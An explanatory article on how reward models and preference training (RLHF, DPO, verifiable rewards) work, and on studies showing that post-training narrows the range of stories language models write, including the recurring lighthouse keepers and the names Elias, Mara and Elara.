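# Reward models trained on human preferences and the limits of judging creative writing

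## How does a language model learn from people's preferences?

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce text that people would choose over other text. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which produces a base model. All training after that is called post-training, and preference training is the part of it that most affects the tone, length, layout and warmth of the model's writing. Nobody can read and compare every text that a training run produces, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which text people would prefer. The whole procedure, from people's comparisons to the adjusted language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

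The method started outside language, when Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained software agents on Atari games by asking people which of two stretches of play they preferred. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied it to text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI extended it to whatever customers typed in. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained in nearly the same way. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. The largest class of customer requests, at 45.6%, was for generating text, including stories. One sample prompt in the paper asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home again, and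 it is a convenient example for following the training.

### From a request to a ranking

A base model continues text, so it has no particular tendency to write that story. A second writing exercise is also a plausible continuation of the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Given the opening of a sentence about the American president in 2006, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of news and facts about the calendar.

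Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to answer requests. Contractors write the answer they would want to see, in this case a complete story about the bear, and training raises the probability of each token of that story given the request. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Lambert reports that output from stronger models has since largely replaced human writing here, so a new model may well be imitating stories that another model wrote. An example also shows only one acceptable story, so the model can't learn from it which of two acceptable stories is better.

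Information about people's preferences comes from comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several stories for the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers at a time, because a single ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. They gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The label is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct or even good, only preferred to the other answer in the pair.

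The raters for this project were about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output, neither of which is a literary qualification. Besides ranking the answers, raters scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality and ticked boxes for whether it followed the instruction, invented facts, contained sexual or violent material, and so on. No box concerned plot, voice or originality. Raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer had wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Members of the public also compare answers. Visitors to the website Arena judge answers from two anonymous models, and OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and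 asked them to choose one.

The time a rater has for one comparison is easier to infer from prices than from published protocols. Lambert, who calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the process, estimates that a single human comparison in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, with some prompts costing above ten. At a wage of 20 dollars an hour, a dollar buys three minutes, or less after the vendor takes its share. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected amateur stories from Reddit that average 550 words. Reading two stories of that length once, at 250 words a minute, takes more than four minutes. An attentive comparison of fiction would therefore fall towards the more expensive end of Lambert's range.

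### Turning choices into a score

Developers usually build the reward model out of the fine-tuned language model. They remove the last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, and put in its place a small one that gives a single number for the prompt and the finished story together. The number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that the chance of a rater preferring story A to story B depends only on the difference between their scores:

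P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one bear story scores 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the first story 69% of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50%.

Training fits these predictions to the labels by minimising, over all the pairs, the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

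If the rater chose the story that scored 1.2, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the network is larger. The correction raises the chosen story's score and lowers the rejected story's score. Fein and colleagues applied this loss to fiction, using 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories with readers' upvotes as the labels.

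Converting preferences into scores loses information. Only the difference between two scores matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 would have worked just as well, and a score on its own doesn't measure a story's merit. The strength of a preference is usually lost too. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early raters marked their choices on an eight-point scale, but training used only which response they preferred. Meta added a term for the strength of preference in Llama 2 and dropped it in Llama 3 because the gain had become too small. A single score per story also can't show why readers disagree. A figure of 69% could mean that every reader slightly prefers the first story, or that 69 readers in 100 love it and the other 31 can't stand it.

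### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new stories about the bear, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring stories more probable. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT, their family of models. Because the reward model scores each story as a whole, a good last line and a slack middle receive the same score, and the algorithm needs many samples to determine which tokens raised it.

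A reward model is an imitation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become less trustworthy as the text moves away from the kind that raters saw. Pushing too far for a higher score can make the writing worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the distance between the model and a frozen copy of it from the start of training. Here x is the prompt, y is a story that the model π writes for it, and π_ref is the frozen copy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of a story's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, averaged over many stories written by π. It is zero when the two models are identical. A large β keeps the model near its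 starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to increase the reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

The objective has an exact solution, which makes the effect of β visible:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two bear stories, then with β at 1, the best model under this objective writes the first story 2.2 times as often as the second, which matches the raters' split of 69 to 31. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^8, or roughly 3,000 to 1. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they push models in this direction, and Slocum and colleagues derive the models' loss of diversity from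 this effect.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut to the same target that appeared in May 2023. It starts from the solution above and rearranges it to give the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

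−log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

The chosen story is y_c and the rejected one is y_r. If β is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen bear story by 3 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the difference between the two changes is 8. Multiplying it by β gives 0.8, which again implies a 69% chance that the chosen story is preferred. The language model now serves as its own reward model, and a text's score is the change in its log-probability multiplied by β.

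DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it works through a stored set of pairs and the model writes nothing during training. Relying on stored pairs is also a weakness, because the loss falls whenever the preferred story becomes more probable relative to the other, even if both are becoming less probable. The lost probability may then go to texts that no rater compared. Lambert finds that published comparisons put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but considers the choice of data far more important than the choice of method.

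### Scores, verdicts and judges

The scoring reward model described above is the most common kind. A generative reward model instead writes its verdict as text. For stories, Fein and colleagues trained one version to output only the letter A or B for the better of two, and another to give reasons before the letter. An LLM judge is a general language model used without such training. A developer gives it instructions, the prompt and the two stories, and asks which story is better. These judges can pick a story merely because it comes first or second, so Fein and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

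Much of the appeal of using a model to label data is that each label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while labels from models are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares.

Specialists differ on which kind of reward model works better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, cites several studies in which generative reward models did better on unfamiliar material than Bradley–Terry models and left less room for exploiting errors in the score. NVIDIA therefore used reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model, partly on Arena votes, to reproduce human rankings and helpfulness ratings. Lambert, however, finds that generative reward models tend to do worse than scoring models on the standard tests.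 Neither conclusion is specific to fiction.

### What a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against test cases, and return pass or fail. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses that result as the reward, so it does not need to predict anyone's preference.

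A program can also check parts of a creative request, such as whether the bear story contains a bear, a seal and a beach and stays under a word limit. One of Lambert's examples asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g, and a few lines of code can confirm whether every sentence does. These checks cannot determine whether the story or poem is good. Lambert also prints two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks the reader which is better. That question has no answer key, unlike a question about the name of a president. Fein and colleagues argue that one prompt can lead to many equally valid stories, so a story's distance from any model answer is a poor measure of its quality.

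Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, are an attempt to combine objective checks with judgment. Lambert reproduces one for a museum exhibit that requires exactly five artefacts, which can be counted, and language that stimulates curiosity, which is a matter of judgment. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies the approach to open-ended writing. A general language model, Qwen3-32B, marks each text on every dimension of a stored rubric, and the marks are combined into a single reward, with a KL penalty as before. Although this reward is a number, it reflects the LLM judge's opinions and not the results of an objective check.

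### How current models combine the steps

Most developers now use both sorts of reward, in varying order. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Its preference pairs don't require a rater's judgment. According to Lambert, the chosen answers come from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the contrast between them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, moves on to software engineering, and ends with RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of the interaction. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA had a generative reward model compare every pair of answers to a prompt, and added a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

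NVIDIA was still collecting new human preference data in October 2026 to train a specialist "alignment teacher" for chat, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). A generative reward model compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another company's model, and the reward is the average score across the items of a rubric.

Two Chinese developers rely on people less. DeepSeek no longer uses scoring reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, such as creative writing, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Instead, the language model judges its own answers against rubrics, and its judgement is trained on a small, varied set of human labels. Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K2, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on the model's technical report. Mathematics and code are graded pass or fail, while for creative writing the model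 compares pairs of its own answers using its internal rubrics.

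## How does training change the fiction a model writes?

Post-training narrows the range of stories that a model writes. To find out which stage is responsible, researchers need copies of the model saved after each stage, known as checkpoints. Most developers release only the finished model, or sometimes the base model as well. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the checkpoints and training data for its Olmo 3 models, so nearly all the stage-by-stage evidence on fiction comes from those models.

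Researchers first suspected preference training of making models' writing less varied. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with RLHF produced less varied text than models that had stopped at SFT. Later work attributed the loss to several training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists previous studies that traced the main loss to DPO in narrative writing, to the reward stage in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning.

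### Finishing other people's stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of fiction. The researchers gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the opening of a human-written story and compared each model's continuation with the author's. The checkpoints were the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

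The openings came from 3,023 short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories by writers recruited for guided workshops, and 100 stories from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. Li and colleagues cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its sentences and sampled five continuations at each cut. The base model received only the opening, while the three post-trained checkpoints also received an instruction to finish the story at about the author's length and keep its tone, style and voice.

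Li and colleagues measure how unevenly a story shifts topic. They represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sentences about similar things have embeddings that are close together. The distance from one sentence to the next is the size of the shift, and the score is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. A story scores high if it describes breakfast for six sentences and then jumps ten years, and low if it shifts by the same amount with every sentence.

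Li and colleagues measure emotion with a classifier that assigns each sentence one of 28 labels. They count anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and put confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise in a second group. For style, they use another embedding model, which represents how a sentence is written more than its subject. They average the embeddings over each continuation and calculate how widely the continuations spread, scaled so that the human endings have a spread of 1.

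For the *New Yorker* stories, Li and colleagues report these results:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from human | – | 8% | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| Conflict (% of sentences) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise or curiosity (%) | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral (%) | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
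| Style variance (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The finished model's average shift through its material is slightly larger than a human writer's, but its shifts vary less in size. In one of the amateur stories, the narrator is drinking with friends, and in the next sentence it is election day. The finished model, continuing from the same point, keeps the friends together while they plan a street dance. When Li and colleagues read pairs with a large gap in scores, they repeatedly found that the model supplied a transition where the human writer cut straight to the next scene.

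Sadness and fear are slightly more common in the finished model's continuations than in the human ones, but conflict and surprise are much less common. These comparisons are approximate, because the classifier sorted only 66% of test sentences into the correct one of four groups. Li and colleagues argue that its errors make human and model text look more alike than they are. Their argument holds if the classifier misreads both kinds of text in the same way.

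Training also reduces the differences between the three sources. Conflict and surprise together make up 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings, 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar. In the finished model's versions, the figures are 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. Style converges even more, with the largest distance between any two sources falling from 0.61 in the human text to 0.01 in the model's. The model wrote in much the same voice after every story, although it had explicit instructions to keep each story's voice.

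### Where the loss occurs

Taken at face value, the table shows that most of the stylistic narrowing happens during SFT, before the model trains on any preference pairs. Style variance drops from 6.03 to 0.84 during SFT, then to 0.49 during DPO. Conflict also falls mainly during SFT, while surprise and curiosity fall mainly during DPO. The loss of unevenness is split about equally between the two stages. The last stage, after DPO, changes little.

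The base model is a poor baseline for this calculation, however. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as plain text, followed by the opening. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 to 0.70. SFT then reduced it to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34, so the two stages removed equal amounts. Much of SFT's apparent effect on style therefore came from the instruction. For topic shifts, by contrast, the base model with the instruction scored 0.100, almost the same as the human 0.101, so post-training was responsible for the entire shortfall.

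The base model's continuations were also odd. Li and colleagues sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 1.2, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often than usual. On *New Yorker* openings, the base model wrote an average of 12 sentences in about 500 words, or 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. The prose was probably rambling, and an average over 12 sentences also varies more by chance than an average over 50. When Li and colleagues recalculated style variance from eight sentences per continuation, the base model's figure fell from 6.03 to 2.50.

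The 47% figure for conflict needs the same caution. The same base model produced 12.2% conflict on the workshop openings and 9.7% on the StoryStar openings, close to the 11.2% and 9.9% in the human endings. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are over-represented on the web, where most pretraining text comes from, but an excess caused by pretraining data should have appeared on those openings too.

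The comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is more reliable, because both received the same prompt and wrote at similar length. Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening, which is similar to what a user sees when asking for another version. Relative to a variance of 1 for the base model, the variance among continuations was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 at the end of training. By this measure, most of the loss in variety occurs during DPO.

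Karouzos and colleagues used a different test and found a different split between training stages. They had the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, and measured the average distance in meaning between two stories for the same prompt. It was 0.540 for the base model, 0.276 after SFT, 0.225 after DPO and 0.202 for the finished model. SFT therefore accounts for 78% of the drop, DPO for 15% and the final reinforcement learning for 7%. By another of their measures, the estimated number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Vocabulary became more varied over the same training, even as the stories became more similar in meaning.

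The two experiments do not directly conflict, because one measures style in continuations of an existing story and the other measures meaning in stories written from a prompt. An opening already fixes the characters, the setting and much of the plot, so SFT has less to narrow.

Karouzos and colleagues can also separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because the Allen Institute trained two versions of the model with the same sequence of methods. The Think version, which reasons before answering, learned at SFT from about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Across 15 tasks, it lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and only another 4% at DPO. The Instruct version, whose examples came from a wider range of sources, lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data strongly affects when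 the loss occurs. Reasoning before answering is not the main cause of the loss, since suppressing it raised the diversity of the Think version's stories only from 0.199 to 0.245.

The Instruct version started its SFT from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT raised the diversity of its stories from 0.240 to 0.276. Training a model to imitate examples can therefore widen its range if the examples are more varied than what it already writes.

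Even so, the two versions ended with nearly the same diversity on stories, at 0.202 and 0.199, because DPO removed less diversity from the version that had already lost more during SFT. Each stage's share of the lost diversity therefore depends on the order of the stages, and it doesn't predict how much diversity a developer would keep by skipping one.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, skipping SFT and DPO. Their story diversity stayed between 0.523 and 0.546, essentially the base level. Their stories didn't get better either. An LLM judge preferred them to the base model's stories about half the time, but preferred those from the finished Think and Instruct models in more than 97% of comparisons.

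Some of the base model's variety therefore consists of failed or irrelevant answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss in diversity remained, so most of it was a real narrowing, but on one coding test less than 10% remained. Stories have no correct answers to select, so this method can't show how much of the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 was a real narrowing.

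Even a large loss of range at SFT could be partly due to preference training of other models. The SFT examples for the Instruct version include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained on preferences. If raters' choices narrowed the way GPT-4 writes, Olmo could learn that narrower style by imitation before its own preference training began. A GPT model also judged some of the Instruct version's DPO pairs. The Olmo checkpoints therefore show when the range narrows in one training sequence, but not how much of the narrowing originated with human raters.

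Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that post-training makes machine style worse. The study compares how often 24 features of general prose, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in model output and in human text. It found no statistically significant difference within any of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. But the test is too weak to support a strong conclusion. In the Olmo pair, the features rose from an average of 8 times their human rate to 105 times, yet the change was not significant because headings alone account for more than four-fifths of that average. Still, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already wrote "delve into" 178 times as often as the human baseline, so at least one phrase that readers associate with chatbots can be present before post-training.

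### Flattening or good editing?

Li and colleagues consider and reject the argument that the trained models' changes amount to good editing. The argument is that good editing also cuts melodrama, steadies a wandering plot and makes the style consistent, and that the base model's continuations needed all three.

They argue that training overshoots, so that fiction that was more emotional than human writing becomes more muted than human writing, and by a wider margin. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, whose share goes from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 points above it. Conflict goes from 27 points above the human level to 12 points below it, so on that measure the trained model is closer to human writing than the base model was.

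The overshoot also did not appear in the other models tested. In Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, conflict and surprise fell between the base model and the finished one, whichever source the opening came from. But the finished models ended within about two points of the human level on *New Yorker* openings and stayed above it on the amateur stories. The severe muting may be specific to Olmo.

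Their other argument is stronger. Professional editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories, so training that acted like a good editor should bring a model's style closer to those stories. Instead, the distance between Olmo's style and that of the *New Yorker* stories roughly doubled from the base model to the finished one, and it also grew for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Over the same training, all four models moved closer to the style of the workshop stories. One magazine can't represent all professional fiction, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and embedding models trained mostly on web prose may exaggerate how far away literary writing is. Even so, the shift was in the same direction in every model family they tested.

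Li and colleagues tested no readers, so none of this shows that people enjoy the flattened stories less. They call the lack of reader tests the most important gap in their work and make no claim about the stories' quality. A quiet, evenly paced story can be good, and it could have the same numbers in the table as a dull one.

### Elias, Mara and Elara

The sameness is easiest to see when a request is open-ended. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five prompts no more specific than "Write a story." They sent each prompt 1,000 times to each of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think), which produced 20,000 stories. Another model then extracted the names, settings and professions, and the researchers looked for the smallest set of words that covered most of the stories.

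At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse", which appeared in 51% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". 404 Media reported that in informal tests, two other models, Grok and DeepSeek, also often began with lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

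The models write a similar type of story but differ in the details they use most. Hamilton and Mimno describe the differences between models as small, which is true across the list as a whole but not for individual words. Gemini uses the name Elias 10,752 times per million words, compared with 9 in Claude's stories. GPT-5.4-Mini tends to use Mara, and Olmo tends to use Elara. Claude rarely uses any of the three names but mentions lighthouses more than twice as often as any of the other models.

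The models' overuse of words like "Elias" and "lighthouse" does not come from human writers. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and about 900 times as often in the generated stories. Of 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit, 235 contain a lighthouse, or fewer than one in a thousand. The words are about as rare in the web pages used to pretrain Olmo, the only one of the four models whose training data Hamilton and Mimno could search.

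The concentration is higher in Olmo's post-training data, where about 3,000 of the 78,958 stories contain at least one of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But the number of such stories falls from 2,092 to 548 and then 370, because the later datasets are much smaller. Many of the other stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, and some contain crude humour or sexual material.

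The tracing rules out the simplest explanation, that the model repeats what it has read most often. Olmo writes "Elara" about 60 times as often as the name occurs in its post-training fiction, and "lighthouse" more than 190 times as often. Some of that gap may arise because the fan fiction was written in response to requests that name its characters, while "Write a story" names none. The lighthouse stories are concentrated in the generic fiction, so their share of the responses to requests like "Write a story" could be well above 3.0%. Hamilton and Mimno do not report that share.

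The evidence that preference training in particular causes the recurring names is weaker than the rising percentages make it seem. Li and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno as having traced the names to preference data, but Hamilton and Mimno examined only the chosen answer in each preference pair. If Elara also appears in the rejected answer, the pair does little to make the model use the name more. If the name appears mainly in chosen answers, DPO would promote it strongly. The published counts can't distinguish these cases. The figure for reinforcement learning is even harder to interpret because the model writes its own answers at that stage. Hamilton and Mimno also took stories only from the finished Olmo model. Sending the same five prompts to its base, SFT and DPO checkpoints would show at which stage the name begins to appear.

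They suspect that the same preference data influenced the other three models, whose developers keep their data private. A habit in one popular model could also spread to many others, since developers often train new models on the output of older ones.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models favour this story because post-training teaches them to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, and so to choose the safest stories they have seen. That would explain why a lighthouse keeper is acceptable, but not why models choose him over thousands of equally harmless characters. A small initial advantage may have been enough, because training with a low β can magnify it enormously.

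## Why does training on preferences narrow the range of stories?

Training on preferences can magnify small differences in how much raters like different kinds of stories. If raters like lighthouse stories slightly better than others, the usual training objective favours a model that writes little else. But if raters like all the stories equally, the objective leaves their proportions unchanged, even when the starting model writes lighthouse stories more often. Researchers have traced the narrowing to the mathematics of the objective, the way it treats disagreement among raters, and raters' liking for familiar text, all of which can operate at once.

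### From rewards to probabilities

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises this sum over every possible story y, with r for the reward, π for the trained model and π_ref for the starting model:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing everything by β doesn't change which probabilities are best. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can then move inside the other logarithm:

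− Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The products in square brackets don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the expression becomes

log Z − KL( π ‖ π_best )

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum lies at π = π_best. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference". It is the starting model with each story's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled.

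When the formula compares two stories, Z cancels:

π_best(A) / π_best(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers A to B, a well-fitted reward model gives the two stories scores that differ by log( p / (1 − p) ). Substituting this difference gives

final odds = starting odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two openings, and 60% of readers prefer the first. The readers' odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With β at 0.1 the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so the best model writes the first opening 98% of the time. With β at 1 the exponent is 1, and the model keeps the readers' 60/40 split. The same calculation for other splits, again with even starting odds, gives these shares for the preferred opening:

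| Readers who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures describe the optimum, which real training doesn't reach. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

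Some developers now use no penalty. Lambert reports that the training recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 leave it out. When his own group trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. At that setting, the optimal model writes only whatever scores highest. Any remaining variety exists because training ended early or changed the model no more than necessary.

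### Disagreement among raters

Slocum and colleagues analyse RLHF with social choice theory, which studies how a group's separate preferences become one decision. A model that wrote the two openings in the ratio 60 to 40 would represent readers proportionally. With β at 0.1, the model writes the majority's choice nearly every time. In their example, 80% of people prefer one text, and the text that the other 20% prefer appears about once in a million answers, even though the minority's labels are not mistakes.

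Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to style. A rater who has no strong preference between two synonyms will choose each about half the time, yet the best model under RLHF would almost always use one of them. The table shows, however, that an exact 50/50 split doesn't change the starting odds, and that a 51/49 split produces near-total dominance only at the bottom of the usual range of β. They also connect the effect to the surge in academic papers of words that ChatGPT overuses. That evidence is weaker, since at least one base model already overused "delve into" before any preference training.

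When raters have different criteria, training on their preferences also favours the story most of them find acceptable, which may not be the favourite of a majority. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an earlier proof that fitting one reward to such raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats on a ballot. For example, 100 readers might rank a strange story, a sentimental one and a pleasant one. Forty rank them strange, pleasant, sentimental, and another forty rank them in the reverse order. The last twenty put the pleasant story first and split evenly over the other two. Only one reader in five likes the pleasant story best, but it beats each rival by 60 to 40 and so gets the highest score. If β is 0.1 and the three stories start out equally likely, the best model writes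 the pleasant one 97% of the time.

The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs:

−β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many texts. The other term is high when the model writes what the starting model would probably have written. Because β multiplies both terms, a developer who raises it to get more variety also pulls the model back towards the starting model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to a high β for this reason in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, since the starting model matches people's preferences less well.

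Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, here written τ, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The result for two texts becomes

final odds = (starting odds)^(β/τ) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/τ)

Suppose the starting model writes the second opening nine times as often as the first, and 60% of readers prefer the first. After ordinary training with β at 0.1, the model writes the first opening 87% of the time. Raising β to 1 lowers that to 14%, far below the readers' 60%, because the starting model's 9-to-1 ratio now outweighs the readers' preference. With τ at 1 and β at 0.1, the first opening appears 55% of the time, which is close to the readers' split.

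Slocum and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. After ordinary DPO, the model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Sampling at a higher temperature produced other names but also strings of nonsense. Soft Preference Learning varied the names and family relationships with far less damage to the prose.

The best settings lay between ordinary training and proportional representation, and quality fell when the weight on entropy was very high. Slocum and colleagues suggest that exaggerating the majority preference somewhat is useful because it filters out mistakes, much as a majority vote does. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of this was probably error. With fiction, it is harder to know what to filter, because a 60/40 split could come from careless reading or from a real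 difference in taste.

### Good stories that start out rare

The range of stories can narrow even if all raters agree. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider a model that reaches its training goal exactly. They find that under common settings this model would produce a narrow range of texts, "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization". Their argument relies only on the formula for the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so it applies to any reward, including a program's pass-or-fail result.

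A low β can narrow the range of stories even when their rewards differ only slightly. With β at 0.001, a reportedly common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one text about 10^43 times as probable as another that was equally probable before training.

Equal rewards cause a problem that the analysis of majorities doesn't show. The exponential term is then 1, so the final odds equal the starting odds whatever the value of β. A story that gets the same reward as the usual one but is a thousand times rarer stays a thousand times rarer. Olmo's stories had lost most of their variety during SFT, so preference training would not bring the lost stories back even if raters liked them just as much.

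To become as likely as a common story, a rare one needs a reward higher by β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it started. If it started a thousand times rarer and β is 0.1, the gap must be 0.69, which means two thirds of raters must prefer it. If β is 0.01, 52% is enough. A low β therefore gives nearly all the probability to whichever story scores higher, which may be the unusual one.

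Other researchers had hoped to keep more variety by reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over texts from the starting model instead of the trained one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the shape of the optimum, but at common settings the optimum still tends to concentrate on one kind of answer.

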